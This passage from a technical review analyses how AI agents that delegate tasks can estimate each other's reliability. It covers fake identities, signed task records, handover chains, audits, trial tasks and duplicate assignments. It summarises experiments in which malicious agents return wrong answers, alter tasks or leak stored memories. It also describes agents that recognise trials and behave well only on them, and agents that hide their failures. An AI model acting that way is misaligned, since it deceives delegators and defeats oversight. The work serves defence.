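Seuken and Parkes assume that each fake identity takes a little effort to create, such as solving a CAPTCHA or obtaining another internet address. If it took none, an attacker could keep collecting the small favours that agents do for newcomers. CAPTCHAs are of little use in a market for AI agents, because they are meant to keep software out. D can also run any number of identities on the same model, and an identity that only posts reviews needs hardly any computing.

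Xiong and colleagues found that 446 batch transactions had created 15,607 ERC-8004 agents on Ethereum, nearly half the total. Some platforms register agents for their users, so bulk registration does not prove fraud. But 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base showed signs of coordination under fake identities. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. The median x402 payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent, enough to pay for three such manipulations on Base.

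D can profit by returning under new identities unless each one costs more than D earns with it before A drops that identity. Suppose a delegate makes a profit of 2 on each task, whether it succeeds or fails, and A drops it after its first failure. With a success rate of 0.4, D does an average of 1/0.6 = 1.67 tasks under each identity and earns 3.33. B, with a success rate of 0.8, does an average of five tasks and earns 10. An entry cost between 3.33 and 10 would therefore deter D and still be worthwhile for B.

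It is harder to deter D from creating identities that only vouch for others. They never do a task for A, so A never sees them fail, and D can use them with every delegator. Suppose one false report wins D an average of 3.33 from each of 1,000 delegators. To deter D, the identity that made the report would have to cost more than 3,330, and an honest newcomer earning 10 per customer would need over 333 customers to recover that. Maximum flow helps because D has to do real work for each delegator or for a peer that the delegator trusts. But if many delegators trust the same peer, working for that peer gives D influence with all of them.

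A refundable deposit is easier on honest newcomers than a fee. Zhang and colleagues propose that the part of the deposit an agent can lose should at least equal the most it could gain from one fraud. If that gain is 10 and the network can take half the deposit, the deposit has to be at least 20. If the network can prove only one fraud in four, the minimum rises to 80. In their simulation, attackers still made a return of about 9% when there was evidence for a quarter of the bad work. The proposal also allows smaller deposits for agents with a high reputation, so newcomers would have to lock up the most money.

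*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends linking every agent to a human principal in a way that other agents can see. D would then need another person willing to lend a name for each new identity that seemed independent. A would recognise D's ten identities as one party but would still see X as independent of D, even if D had paid X to vouch for it.

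## Signed records and delegation chains

D claims 40 successes, but A has only D's word for them. If the client in each task had signed a record of the task, D could show A those records and A could check the signatures. A digital signature is a code that an agent computes from a message using a private key that only it should have. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message.

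### Encounter tickets

Li and colleagues designed encounter tickets to stop message carriers from inventing meetings. Each device has one identity and a certificate in which a central authority confirms its public key. The network divides time into numbered intervals. When B comes within range of the clinic's device, the two do the following:

1. They exchange certificates if they have not met before, and each proves that it holds its private key.
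2. They agree on the number of the current interval.
3. The device with the higher identity number writes a ticket with both identities and the interval, and signs it.
4. The other device checks the ticket, adds its own signature and returns it. Both keep a copy.
5. They create no further ticket until the next interval, even if they disconnect and reconnect.

When B later meets A, B has to show these tickets instead of just reporting a total, and A checks both signatures on each one. D cannot produce a ticket for a clinic it never visited, because it lacks the clinic's key. Destinations also sign their acknowledgements, so D cannot forge one to make other carriers delete their copies.

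EBR needs this kind of protection because a device's reported encounter value determines its share of the copies. Nelson and colleagues proposed a way to secure it against black holes. With tickets, A could calculate D's value itself. To claim a value of 95 instead of 5, D would have needed 185 tickets from the latest window, assuming *α* = 0.5 and a previous value of 5. But EBR counts meetings with any device, so D could collect genuine tickets in a crowded market or from other devices that its owner controls.

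An attacker can also collect genuine tickets for a single destination. D could wait outside the clinic all morning, collect a ticket in every interval, then leave and attract messages that it will never deliver. Li and colleagues call this tailgating. Allowing only one ticket per interval slows the attack but does not prevent it.

Their solution is to check whether D would have been useful to A in the past, instead of counting tickets. For each earlier meeting between A and D, A checks whether a message handed over then could have reached the clinic before its deadline, directly or through other devices. The meeting counts as a success if it could, and as a failure if not. Suppose D spent three intervals at the clinic and then met A twice, but neither time was there a route that would have got a message back to the clinic by the deadline. Ticket counting credits D with three meetings with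 the clinic. The new method records no successes in two attempts, so the (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) formula gives D a delivery chance of 0.25.

The method also reduces estimates that rest on little evidence. If *a* is the number of successes plus one and *b* the number of failures plus one, the uncertainty is

*u* = 12*ab* / ((*a* + *b*)² (*a* + *b* + 1)).

The value *u* is the variance of A's belief about D, scaled to equal 1 when A has no evidence. Multiplying the estimate by 1 − *u* gives a cautious score called "belief", and adding *u* to that score gives an optimistic one called "plausibility". D has a *u* of 0.45 and a belief score of 0.14.

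The same calculation works for A's first-hand record of tasks:

| Peer | Record | Estimate | Uncertainty | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| C | 3 of 3 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| D | none | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

A picks B, the best peer, if it ranks peers by belief, but picks D, the peer it knows nothing about, if it ranks them by plausibility. A should use belief only for ranking, because belief is not a chance of success, and should still compare the ordinary estimate with its threshold of 0.65.

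Li and colleagues tested tailgating in their simulated bus network. Each attacker collected 40 genuine tickets by following one destination before it contacted other devices. Tailgating harmed MaxProp, which counts meetings, the most, and the new method improved the delivery rate by almost 30% on average. In another test, a single attacker followed its target for an hour every morning and attracted half as many messages under the new method as under ticket counting. When attackers tailgated only on the first day, halving the weight of old evidence each day sharply reduced the number of messages they attracted.

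An attacker can still get a good estimate by repeatedly travelling between A and the clinic, as a good carrier would. It can then drop every message, because tickets record only that two devices met.

### What two signatures prove

A client and a delegate could sign a record of each task in the same way. Two valid signatures would show that the holders of both keys agreed on the record. D could no longer invent tasks for honest clients or change a client's recorded failure into a success.

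The signatures do not show that the work was good or that the parties are independent. If a client doesn't notice that an answer to a visa question is wrong, both parties will sign a record of success. D's fake identities will sign whatever D wants. Li and colleagues acknowledge that two colluding devices could sign tickets for meetings dated in the future, and they leave collusion to later work. A might still catch such a lie. If D and its partner claim to meet every hour but messages between them take days to arrive, their tickets are probably false.

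Requiring both signatures also lets either party block a record. If D fails at a task, it can refuse to sign, leaving A with a report of failure that other agents can't distinguish from a false accusation. A could reduce this problem by having D sign a record when D accepts the task, before either of them knows the result. D has a reason to sign at that point because it wants the task. If no jointly signed result follows, other agents can see that something went wrong, though not who was responsible.

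### Witnesses and missing records

D can also show A only the records that make D look good. The signatures on its 40 successes may all be genuine while D hides its 60 failures. Omissions are detectable only if another party holds evidence that the missing records exist.

Li and Cao (2012), in *Mitigating Routing Misbehavior in Disruption Tolerant Networks*, proposed a scheme to catch carriers that drop messages. Each device keeps a few signed records of its previous contacts, and the next device it meets uses them to check whether it has dropped anything. For example, if the record of D's meeting with A shows that D took three messages, the next device, C, can check whether D still has them or has passed them on. D might try to hide a drop by showing C an older record, so the scheme also sends a small part of each record to several other devices, called witnesses, which can collect records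 and detect inconsistencies between them. Devices then limit how many messages they give to a carrier that witnesses have caught. Li and Cao report that the scheme was efficient and effective in simulations based on recorded contacts.

A similar method could expose D's missing failures. Suppose each task record carries a running number that D signs. If D numbers its hundred tasks from 1 to 100 and shows only the successes, A will see 60 gaps. To avoid gaps, D has to give the task after a failure the same number as the failed one. D has then signed two records with the same number, and anyone who sees both can prove that D misreported.

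Suppose each client sends its record to one randomly chosen witness, and A can reach a tenth of the witnesses. The chance that A finds at least one of the 60 hidden failures is 1 − 0.9^60, or 99.8%. If D had hidden only one failure, A would find it 10% of the time. The method therefore works best against delegates that hide many failures. It does not help if D does some of its work under another name with a separate set of numbers.

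A has to believe that the witnesses are independent of D. If D could choose them, it would choose identities it controls, which would never report a conflict. A central judge avoids this problem. *A Probabilistic Misbehavior Detection Scheme towards Efficient Trust Establishment in Delay-tolerant Networks*, by Zhu, Du and colleagues, proposes iTrust, in which a trusted authority is periodically available and judges each device from the routing evidence it has collected. A then needs to trust only the authority, but somebody has to run it and every participant has to accept its judgments.

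### When a delegate passes the work on

A may learn little from even a complete and honest record of B if B hands part of the work to someone else. Suppose a task has four steps, each done by a different agent that succeeds 90% of the time. If one failure ruins the result and the failures are independent, the chance of success is 0.9^4, or about 0.66, which is barely above A's threshold. A fifth step would reduce it to 0.59. For a four-step chain to succeed 90% of the time, each agent would have to succeed about 97.4% of the time.

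A chooses the first delegate, which then chooses the next. Suppose B does half of a task with a success rate of 0.8 and passes on the rest. If B picks C, the chance that both halves succeed is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and A gains 1.2 on average. If B picks D, the chance is 0.32, and A loses 3.6 on average. In either case, A would do better to keep the task and gain 3.

A's first-hand record of B helps predict the outcome of such tasks only while B uses the same subcontractors. If A cannot see who did which part, it will also count D's failures against B and credit B with C's successes. A record of each handover would let A separate B's results from those of C and D.

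### How agents choose the next delegate in a chain

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies "hop-by-hop" delegation, in which no agent plans the whole chain. Each agent does the part it can, describes the remaining work and picks the next agent. The chain ends when an agent decides that the task is complete and sends the result to the user.

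A registry lists each agent's capabilities as a set of scores. The system chooses the first agent by comparing these scores with the capabilities the user asked for. After that, a language model makes each choice using the scores of neighbouring agents and a few past tasks from the current agent's memory that most resemble the present one.

In AgentNet, the existing system that Laws and colleagues used, these records come from a training phase. The agents work on tasks with known answers, and the system adjusts their scores and connections according to the results. After a success, each agent that took part stores what happened. The records stop changing when training ends, because the system no longer has known answers to learn from.

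An agent's memory therefore contains no failures, and the agent can identify a poor peer only from the capability scores. Those scores can go out of date. If an attacker takes over B after training, B keeps the scores it earned when it was honest.

The experiments ran teams of four agents on HiddenBench, a set of tasks in which each agent has only some of the necessary information. Each team trained on 20 tasks and then attempted 20 new ones five times each. Without an attacker, teams running gpt-6.1-sol solved 91% of the tasks, and teams running Qwen3.8-27B, a weaker open-weight model, solved 38%.

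Laws and colleagues then made one randomly chosen agent malicious and tested thirteen attacks. The table gives results for some of these attacks when the task reached the malicious agent. The failure rates cover only tasks that the team had solved without an attacker.

| What the malicious agent did | gpt-6.1-sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Returned a wrong answer | 100% failed | 100% failed |
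| Changed the user's task | 100% failed | 100% failed |
| Got another agent to return a wrong answer | 86% failed | 91% failed |
| Passed on a false intermediate result | 46% failed | 86% failed |
| Altered the list of completed work | 43% failed | 56% failed |
| Always delegated to the least capable peer | 6.7 times as many steps | 3.3 times as many steps |
| Obtained a peer's relevant stored tasks | 94% leaked | 55% leaked |

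In the attacks on correctness, the task never reached the malicious agent in about three runs out of ten with gpt-6.1-sol and four out of ten with Qwen, so the agent could do no damage in those runs. An agent that always returned a wrong answer therefore spoiled about 71% of the tasks that its gpt-6.1-sol team would otherwise have solved.

When a malicious agent passed on a false intermediate result, gpt-6.1-sol teams still reached the right answer more than half the time. The 0.9^4 calculation assumes that one bad step always ruins the task, so it can underestimate how often a chain succeeds when later agents notice or work around an error.

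A malicious agent could do damage just by delegating badly. When it always passed tasks to the least capable peer, gpt-6.1-sol teams took 2.7 times as long and their accuracy fell from 91% to 74%. Accuracy did not fall in Qwen teams, probably because the extra steps gave the agents more chances to share information. Other attacks created extra work by adding irrelevant text or passing tasks in circles. In the worst case, agents had to read 7.7 times as much text.

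The leaked tasks are the same records that agents use to choose delegates, so an agent that keeps detailed records to choose well can also leak more if a peer persuades it to share them.

None of the attacks involved false capability scores or false records of past work. The study shows how much harm a bad delegate can do after it receives a task, but not how easily it could use a false history to get one.

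### A signed chain of handovers

To make each agent answerable for its part, Laws and colleagues designed a protocol that links signed messages into a chain:

1. The user signs a message containing the task, a deadline and a list of the agents allowed to work on it.
2. Each agent writes a message with its own result, the remaining work, the time, the step number and the identity of the next agent.
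3. It adds a hash of the previous message, which is a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed that message.
4. It signs its message and sends the whole chain to the next agent.
5. The next agent checks the signatures and hashes, as well as the deadline, the identities and whether it has already accepted this step.
6. The last agent returns the result and the chain to the user, who can pass them to an auditor.

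Suppose A sends a question to B, which passes it to D, and D returns a wrong answer. D cannot excuse its mistake by altering B's instructions, because it would need B's signature on the altered version. A can see whether B garbled the question or D answered it badly. Laws and colleagues prove that an attacker has only a negligible chance of changing an honest agent's message, or the message that came before it, without breaking the chain. The checks take milliseconds, so they add almost nothing to the language models' running time.

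The proof protects only honest agents' messages. If B and D colluded and handled consecutive steps, they could agree on a false account of what passed between them before anyone else received it. Laws and colleagues assume that malicious agents do not collude and that users are honest.

The chain also cannot settle every dispute between two agents. If C rejects a message from D, claiming that its signature is invalid, D may have sent a bad message or C may be making a false accusation. Nobody else saw the exchange, so the auditor blames both. When a task misses its deadline, the auditor also blames two agents: the last one known to have passed the task on and the one that should have received it.

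Laws and colleagues suggest that a reputation system could distinguish C from D over time. If D is malicious, it will repeatedly appear in suspicious pairs, while its partners will have clean records with everyone else. This depends on D having several partners. If D deals only with C, and C mostly with D, they will look almost equally suspicious.

The auditor can be certain about one kind of misconduct. If D signs two different messages for the same step of the same task, perhaps to send the work in two directions, the two messages together prove that D broke the rules. The protocol cannot prevent this, but the auditor can detect it if it obtains both messages, so it may ask all the agents for their copies.

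### How well an auditor can assign blame

An agent can follow every rule of the protocol and still do bad work, so after checking the signatures, the auditor gives a language model a summary of each step and asks it to name the malicious agent. Each summary shows what work the agent at that step received, what it did and what it passed on.

Across the thirteen attacks, the auditor blamed the malicious agent 98% of the time, sometimes along with an innocent one. Its precision was only 83%, because four of the attacks broke a rule on a link between two agents, and the auditor blamed both. False intermediate results were the hardest attack to attribute, and the auditor traced them correctly in 83% of cases. Each agent in HiddenBench knows facts that the others do not, so a false fact can look like a true one that only one agent has. An agent that always delegated to its least capable peer was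 also somewhat harder to spot, at 92%.

The auditor's instructions made a large difference. When Laws and colleagues asked the auditor only to find the agent responsible for a mistake, it named the malicious agent 64% of the time on seven of the attacks. When they told it that one agent was malicious and described what such an agent might want, it succeeded 96% of the time on the same attacks. For the attack of delegating to the least capable peer, the rate rose from 30% to 92%. An auditor that isn't looking for malice can easily mistake a deliberately poor choice of delegate for an honest error.

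But these instructions assume that every chain contains exactly one malicious agent, and the auditor must name an agent even if none looks guilty. The tests included only chains with an attacker, so they do not measure how the auditor handles failures without one. With no attacker present, teams running gpt-6.1-sol failed 9% of tasks. At that rate, if attackers spoiled 10 tasks in 1,000 and users audited every failure, the auditor would also receive about 90 failures with no attacker and accuse an innocent agent in each, so about nine in ten accusations would be false. A could use the auditor to investigate a chain it already had reason to suspect, but should not add every accusation to its records.

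Any user can run the cryptographic checks, so A does not have to trust someone else to do them. To find out who did bad work, A has to trust the language model's judgment. A also has to trust whoever runs the model, unless A runs the audit itself.

### Contracts and labelled claims

A signed chain records what happened after the handover, but A can also write down its terms beforehand. The LLM Delegate Protocol, which Prakash extended in the paper on the provenance paradox, lets a delegator attach a contract to a task. The contract states the objective, success criteria, budget and deadline, and can limit how many times agents may pass the work on.

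In one example, a delegator asks for a summary of a report and allows 6,000 tokens, the units in which providers measure a language model's text. The delegate uses 8,200. If the contract is "fail-closed", the delegator's software rejects the result as a breach but keeps the text, so the delegator can still use it. If the contract is "fail-open", the software accepts the result and logs the breach.

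The contract states A's expectations more than it enforces them. Only the delegator's software checks compliance, and the delegate may misreport how many tokens it used. The criteria for success are ordinary text that a program cannot reliably check. The protocol records the limit on passing work along but does not enforce it, so B could agree to do a task itself and still give it to D. A delegate whose software does not recognise contracts ignores them.

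The protocol replaces free-text error messages with categories such as connection failure, lack of capability and breach of contract. This could improve A's records, since a lost connection is weak evidence about whether B can answer visa questions. But if A relies on the delegate to choose the category, D can report its wrong answers as connection failures.

Quality scores carry a label for their origin, and each score applies only to one skill:

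| Label | Who produces the score | What A has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Self-claimed | the delegate | that the delegate is honest |
| Runtime-observed | the protocol's software, from recent tasks | that the software can measure quality |
| Issuer-attested | a third party, such as an organisation's evaluation service | that the issuer is competent and independent of the delegate |
| Externally benchmarked | an outside service that runs standard tests | that the tests resemble A's tasks and the delegate has not changed since |

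A can ignore self-claimed scores or give them less weight. If it ignored them, D's 40 successes would no longer count. But a label is only useful if D cannot choose it. The protocol does not yet include signed claims or a way to identify issuers, both of which Prakash lists as future work, so D could label its own score as externally benchmarked. Until these features exist, A would have to contact the supposed issuer to ask whether it had ever tested D.

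The protocol also labels each result by who checked it: nobody, the delegate, another agent, a software tool or a human. Each result comes with a list of the agents that handled the task. If B and D both worked on a visa question and D checked the final answer, A can see that the checker also helped produce the answer. In Prakash's description, the list's entries are not linked by signatures, unlike those in the chain by Laws and colleagues.

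### Writing reputations to a ledger

A network can store every agent's reputation on a blockchain instead of having each agent carry its own records. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which programs on the blockchain register agents, assign tasks and update reputations. Agents with higher scores for a task are more likely to get it. An agent's score rises with its reputation and with how well its skills match the task, and falls with its current workload.

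After each task, the system updates the agent's reputation by taking a weighted average of the old figure and a new performance score, as EBR does for encounter values. The performance score combines the quality of the result with how quickly the agent delivered it. A similar rule updates a separate score for each skill the task required. Everyone can see that the program applied the rule correctly, and nobody can quietly change a score later.

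The skill scores begin as the agent's own claims. Qi and colleagues argue that agents have no reason to exaggerate, because the formula for an agent's gain subtracts a penalty for each required skill it lacks. But the system initially calculates this penalty from the skills the agent declares. If D claims a skill it lacks, the calculated penalty falls and D becomes more likely to get the work.

A false skill claim matters less as results come in. Suppose D claims a skill score of 1 for visa questions, its results average 0.4, and each update gives the old score a weight of 0.9. After seven tasks, D's score falls to 0.69, just below the 0.70 that C honestly claimed. D could then register again under a new name, unless doing so costs more than it gained from the false claim.

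Qi and colleagues simulated 20 agents over 50 rounds of five household tasks each. The success rate rose from 80% in the first round to 94% in the last. They credit the rise to a feedback loop in which the system increasingly gives work to agents with high reputations and suitable skills.

The reported reputations do not fit this explanation well. All agents started at 0.5, and task quality scores averaged 0.82, so reputations should have risen towards that level. Instead, they averaged 0.49 at the end and ranged only from 0.43 to 0.56. Such small differences could hardly have had much influence on who got the work. In a worked example from round 31, three agents have reputations between 0.72 and 0.84, far above any final value. The improvement may have come from agents becoming more selective, since they bid for 92% of tasks in the first round but only 55% from round 40 onwards.

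The system recorded about 67 transactions per round, or 13 for each task. Each transaction took 2.2 seconds on average to confirm on a private test network running on a single machine. A public blockchain could be much slower, and each transaction would carry a fee.

The ledger keeps whatever performance score it receives. According to Qi and colleagues, this score can come from automatic measurements or from the client that issued the task. If the client is one of D's own identities, the ledger will permanently store a false success. An honest client can also misjudge the answer to its visa question. The simulation avoided both problems because a program decided at random whether each task succeeded, with better odds for agents whose skills matched the task. No agent lied about its skills or results, so the rise from 80% to 94% does not show how well the system would cope with an agent like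 D.

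## Limiting the loss through trial tasks, audits and duplicate assignments

A signed record can show that D did forty tasks for real clients, but not that it did them well. If a delegate's history remains in doubt, A can pay for its own evidence or arrange the work so that a bad delegate does less harm. Both options cost something, and A can always gain 3 by doing the task itself.

### Trial tasks

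A trial task is one whose answer A already knows, such as a visa question it has settled before. Suppose each trial costs A one unit in fees and effort. A believes that D is either excellent, with a success rate of 0.95, or poor, with a rate of 0.4. A gives D up to three trials, stops at the first failure and uses D only if it passes all three. An excellent agent passes all three 86% of the time, and a poor one 6% of the time.

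A's alternative is C, with an estimated gain of 6 per task. An excellent D would earn A 9, which is 3 more, while a poor D would lose 2, which is 8 less. If A considers the two equally likely, the trials add an average of

0.5 × 0.857 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.064 × 8 = 1.03

to each later task. They cost 2.2 on average, so they pay for themselves if A has at least three more tasks of this kind.

Trials lead to a larger loss when good newcomers are rare. If only one in ten is excellent, about 40% of the agents that pass three trials are still poor, and an agent that passes is worth 4.6 per task, less than C. With five trials, 89% of those that pass are excellent, but A needs 13 later tasks to make up for what it lost on the trials. A should not run trials for a single task.

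Even long tests miss rare failures. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write programs to the same specification and kept the 48 that passed all 200 screening cases. On a million further cases, 21 of the 48 failed at least once. The worst failed on about 1% of them, and a program with that failure rate would pass 200 random cases roughly one time in eight.

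Those programs were not trying to appear better than they were. An agent that recognises a trial can do it carefully, perhaps by paying for a stronger model, and then spend less on real work. If a poor D passes as often as an excellent one, A learns nothing from three passes. D is still equally likely to be poor or excellent, so it is worth 3.5 per task on average, and A gives up 2.5 per task by choosing D over C.

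D can recognise a trial most easily by its size. A can disguise a trial as a large task, but then it has to pay a large task's fee. It is cheaper for A to cap the value of the tasks it gives D, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest for low-trust agents, and to raise the cap only after D has done well on tasks close to it. The cap limits how much D can take, though it does not reveal whether D is waiting to cheat on a more valuable task.

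### How often to audit

A trial tests D before it gets real work. An audit checks a claim or a result afterwards, and works best when D cannot predict which ones A will check. Suppose a false claim gains D 4 if A misses it and costs D 12 if A catches it. If A checks a share *p* of claims and every check is accurate, D's average gain from lying is

(1 − *p*) × 4 − *p* × 12 = 4 − 16*p*.

This is zero or less once *p* is at least 1/4. For a gain *G* and a penalty *L*, the minimum *p* is *G*/(*G* + *L*). If each check costs A 4, checking a quarter of claims costs it an average of 1 per claim. If D kept its gain of 4 even after A caught it, A would have to check at least a third of claims.

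*ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for checking outsourced training of language models, uses the same condition. If an auditor replays 10 of 200 records, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain to deter a provider from falsifying one record. A penalty of 1.45 times the gain is enough to deter it from falsifying ten, because the auditor is much more likely to find at least one of them.

Large lies are therefore easier to deter. If D recorded 24 failures among its forty tasks as successes, A would catch the lie 60% of the time by checking one random entry and 85% of the time by checking two. But checking entries cannot reveal failures that D left out of the record.

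Checks also miss lies. If a check catches a lie with probability *d*, A catches a share *pd* of lies, so *pd* has to be at least 1/4:

| Lies that a check catches | Claims to check if the penalty is 12 | Penalty needed if A checks a quarter of claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 12 |
| 80% | 31% | 16 |
| 50% | 50% | 28 |
| 25% | 100% | 60 |

If checks catch fewer than a quarter of lies, A cannot deter D with a penalty of 12 even by checking every claim.

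A also has to keep paying for audits after they deter D and stop finding lies, because D can start lying again if A stops. A can use the audit results to track D's honesty separately from its reliability. *Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (2026) estimates honesty as (passes + 1)/(audits + 2), the same formula A already uses for tasks.

### Penalties and false accusations

Audits deter D from cheating only if D has something to lose. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a market in which strangers run language models on their own graphics cards for pay. The market holds each payment for a period, such as a week, and a worker caught cheating by an auditor loses all the payments still on hold. A public random number, published only after the worker has delivered, determines which jobs are audited. This prevents the worker from being honest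 only on audited jobs and the operator from secretly choosing whom to check.

A busy worker has more pay on hold to lose, so the auditor can check a smaller share of its jobs. Suppose a worker does 2,000 jobs a day, an audit detects cheating 90% of the time, and cheating on a job saves the worker as much as the job pays. Auditing one job in 12,600 is just enough to make cheating unprofitable. Doubling that rate for safety means auditing each worker about once every three days, however many jobs it does. A newcomer has no pay on hold, so the auditor checks its first two jobs and is still checking about one in five by the tenth.

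Honest workers also lose their held payments when a check wrongly flags their work. Suppose they will leave the market if this costs them more than 1% of their income. With the same checks, no more than 0.9% of audited honest jobs can then be wrongly flagged. If more are, no audit rate can both deter cheats and keep honest workers. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it raises honest workers' losses in the same proportion.

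In the simplest case, an auditor reruns the same model on similar hardware and compares the outputs. A cannot test advice on a visa question this way, and a careful checker could easily misjudge more than 1% of good answers. Lin, who works for an AI company, and Zhang derive these figures from a model. Neither their work nor *ReplayAudit* measures whether the audits deter anyone.

### Asking an adviser and checking one option

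A can also pay for checks before it chooses. Suppose X knows how well B, C and D would each do the task but has a favourite of its own. Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, analyse choices like this one:

1. A principal has to choose one of several options, or none. It knows how likely each option is to have each possible value, but not the actual values.
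2. An adviser knows all the values. Its own payoff depends on which option the principal chooses.
3. The principal commits to a rule that sets what it will inspect and choose after each message from the adviser.
4. The adviser sends the message that leads to the best result for itself, whether or not the message is true.
5. The principal follows its rule. Each inspection costs a fixed amount and reveals that option's true value.

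The principal's payoff is the value of the chosen option, minus the cost of inspections and any fee for consulting the adviser.

Inspection without advice can be very wasteful. Suppose there are 100 options, each with a 1% chance of being worth 100 and otherwise worth nothing, and each inspection costs 1. On its own, the principal can gain at most 1 on average, by choosing an option without inspecting it. If it asks the adviser to name one option and accepts that option only if an inspection shows it is worth 100, the average gain is almost 63. The adviser gains nothing by naming a worthless option, because the principal will reject it.

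Always inspecting the adviser's proposal can also be a mistake. If an option is certain to be worth 10 and inspecting it costs 10, the principal should choose it without inspecting it.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues combine two simple rules for the principal. One is to take the option with the highest average value without inspecting it. The other is to ask the adviser for one proposal, inspect it, and accept it if its value minus the inspection cost reaches a set threshold. When advice is free, the better of these rules gives the principal at least a third of what the best possible rule would, even if the adviser's interests are as unfavourable as possible.

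To see why, let *M* be the highest average value of any option. Let *S* be the average, over all cases, of the highest value any single option has after subtracting the cost of inspecting it, or zero if no option is worth inspecting. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee more than *M* + *S*. Choosing without inspection gives *M*, and inspecting one proposal gives at least *S*/2. If the better of the two gives *V*, then *M* is at most *V* and *S* is at most 2*V*, so no rule can guarantee more than 3*V*.

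If every inspection costs the same, another rule guarantees half the optimum. The guarantee weakens if there is a fee for advice, falling to a quarter of the optimum when the fee is a quarter of *S*. For some larger fees, Hajiaghayi and colleagues have no guarantee. Finding the best rule exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

A could ask X for one name and check only that candidate. But the model assumes that an inspection reveals the exact value. In practice, A might use its whole budget checking D and still not know whether D's success rate was 0.4 or 0.7.

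### Giving one task to two agents

If the available checks are too weak or expensive, A can give the same task to both B and C. On A's estimates, B fails with probability 0.25 and C with probability 0.20. If their failures are independent, at least one succeeds with probability

1 − 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.95.

If A can recognise the good result, a second assignment raises its expected gain from 6 with C alone to 9, so the second assignment is worth up to 3. A could plausibly recognise the good result if the task is to write computer code and A has a good set of tests.

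A gains much less from duplicate assignments if it can't tell which result is good. B and C are both right 60% of the time and both wrong 5% of the time, and in the other 35% exactly one is right. If A always follows C when they differ, it succeeds 80% of the time, the same as with C alone. If A adds D and takes a majority vote, it would succeed 71% of the time at the three agents' true success rates, compared with 80% for B alone.

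Disagreement can still serve as a warning. Suppose A accepts an answer only when B and C agree, and otherwise does the task itself. If it is a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always agree, so A's expected gain is

0.60 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 + 0.35 × 3 = 6.55.

This is 0.55 more than with C alone, before subtracting what A pays for the second answer. A also needs enough time left to do the task.

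A can discourage bad work by duplicating only some tasks. *Efficient Query Verification on Outsourced Data* (2012) describes contracts in which the owner of a database sends a small random share of its queries to two servers and imposes fines if the answers differ. Duplicating 10% of queries raises the total price by 10%. In one version, the owner investigates each mismatch and fines only servers whose answers were wrong. The method fails if both servers give the same wrong answer.

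### Why agents fail together

B and C are likely to make some of the same mistakes if they use the same underlying language model, even if they have different owners. If B fails whenever C does, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.80 instead of 0.95, and the second assignment adds nothing.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found signs of confident errors shared across companies, though that comparison covered only 46 questions.

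The problem remains when another language model picks the better result. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging others overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much coinciding failures reduce the benefit of duplication. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, and a majority vote among five programs was correct 91% of the time. Voting achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Failures coincided even more on unusual inputs, where A most needs a second opinion.

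Ron and colleagues also found that at least two of their 48 programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometric mistake, even when different agents had written them in different programming languages. Majority votes among three programs nevertheless cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

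Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. The other programs averaged about 173 failures each. Duplication seems to protect A better against one unusually bad delegate than against mistakes that most delegates make. A should therefore prefer a second delegate that uses a different model, although A may have no evidence of which model it uses beyond the delegate's own claim.

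### How far copies protect messages

Routing protocols such as MaxProp rely heavily on duplication, since many devices carry copies of the same message. Some researchers hoped that this would make it unnecessary to authenticate devices, which would let more of them join. Earlier tests of four simple attacks on MaxProp supported this idea. One was just dropping messages, and Choo and colleagues explain why the other three also did little harm:

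- Ordinary junk messages got no priority, and devices deleted them after delivery.
- Reversing the values in contact tables mattered little when devices had time to exchange everything they held.
- Attackers could forge an acknowledgement only for a message they already knew about.

The combined attack got around most of these limits. Its junk messages were undeliverable, so they stayed in circulation and honest devices kept copying them, which is why one or two attackers were enough. More storage did not help, because the junk filled that too.

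The damage depended on how many hand-overs a message needed. In an artificial network of 40 devices in eight groups, a single attacker flooding the network with junk reduced the share of its own group's messages that reached distant groups from 77% to 9%. Messages within the group were unaffected because their senders usually met the destination directly. A version of MaxProp that ignored contact tables and prioritized messages with fewer hand-overs withstood the flooding much better.

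Choo and colleagues argue that checking identities would not stop the attack unless devices also authenticated contact tables and acknowledgements. Similarly, duplicate assignments protect A against a delegate that loses its work, but not if false claims determine who gets the duplicates, as they can under EBR's copy-splitting rule, so A should choose its second delegate as carefully as its first.

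### A procedure for A

Suppose A has one visa question with the usual payoffs and could not recognise a wrong answer by reading it. A second delegate would cost an extra 1. A can proceed as follows:

1. **Set the threshold.** With these payoffs, A needs a success chance above 0.65.
2. **Estimate each peer from first-hand records.** The estimates are 0.80 for C, 0.75 for B and 0.50 for D.
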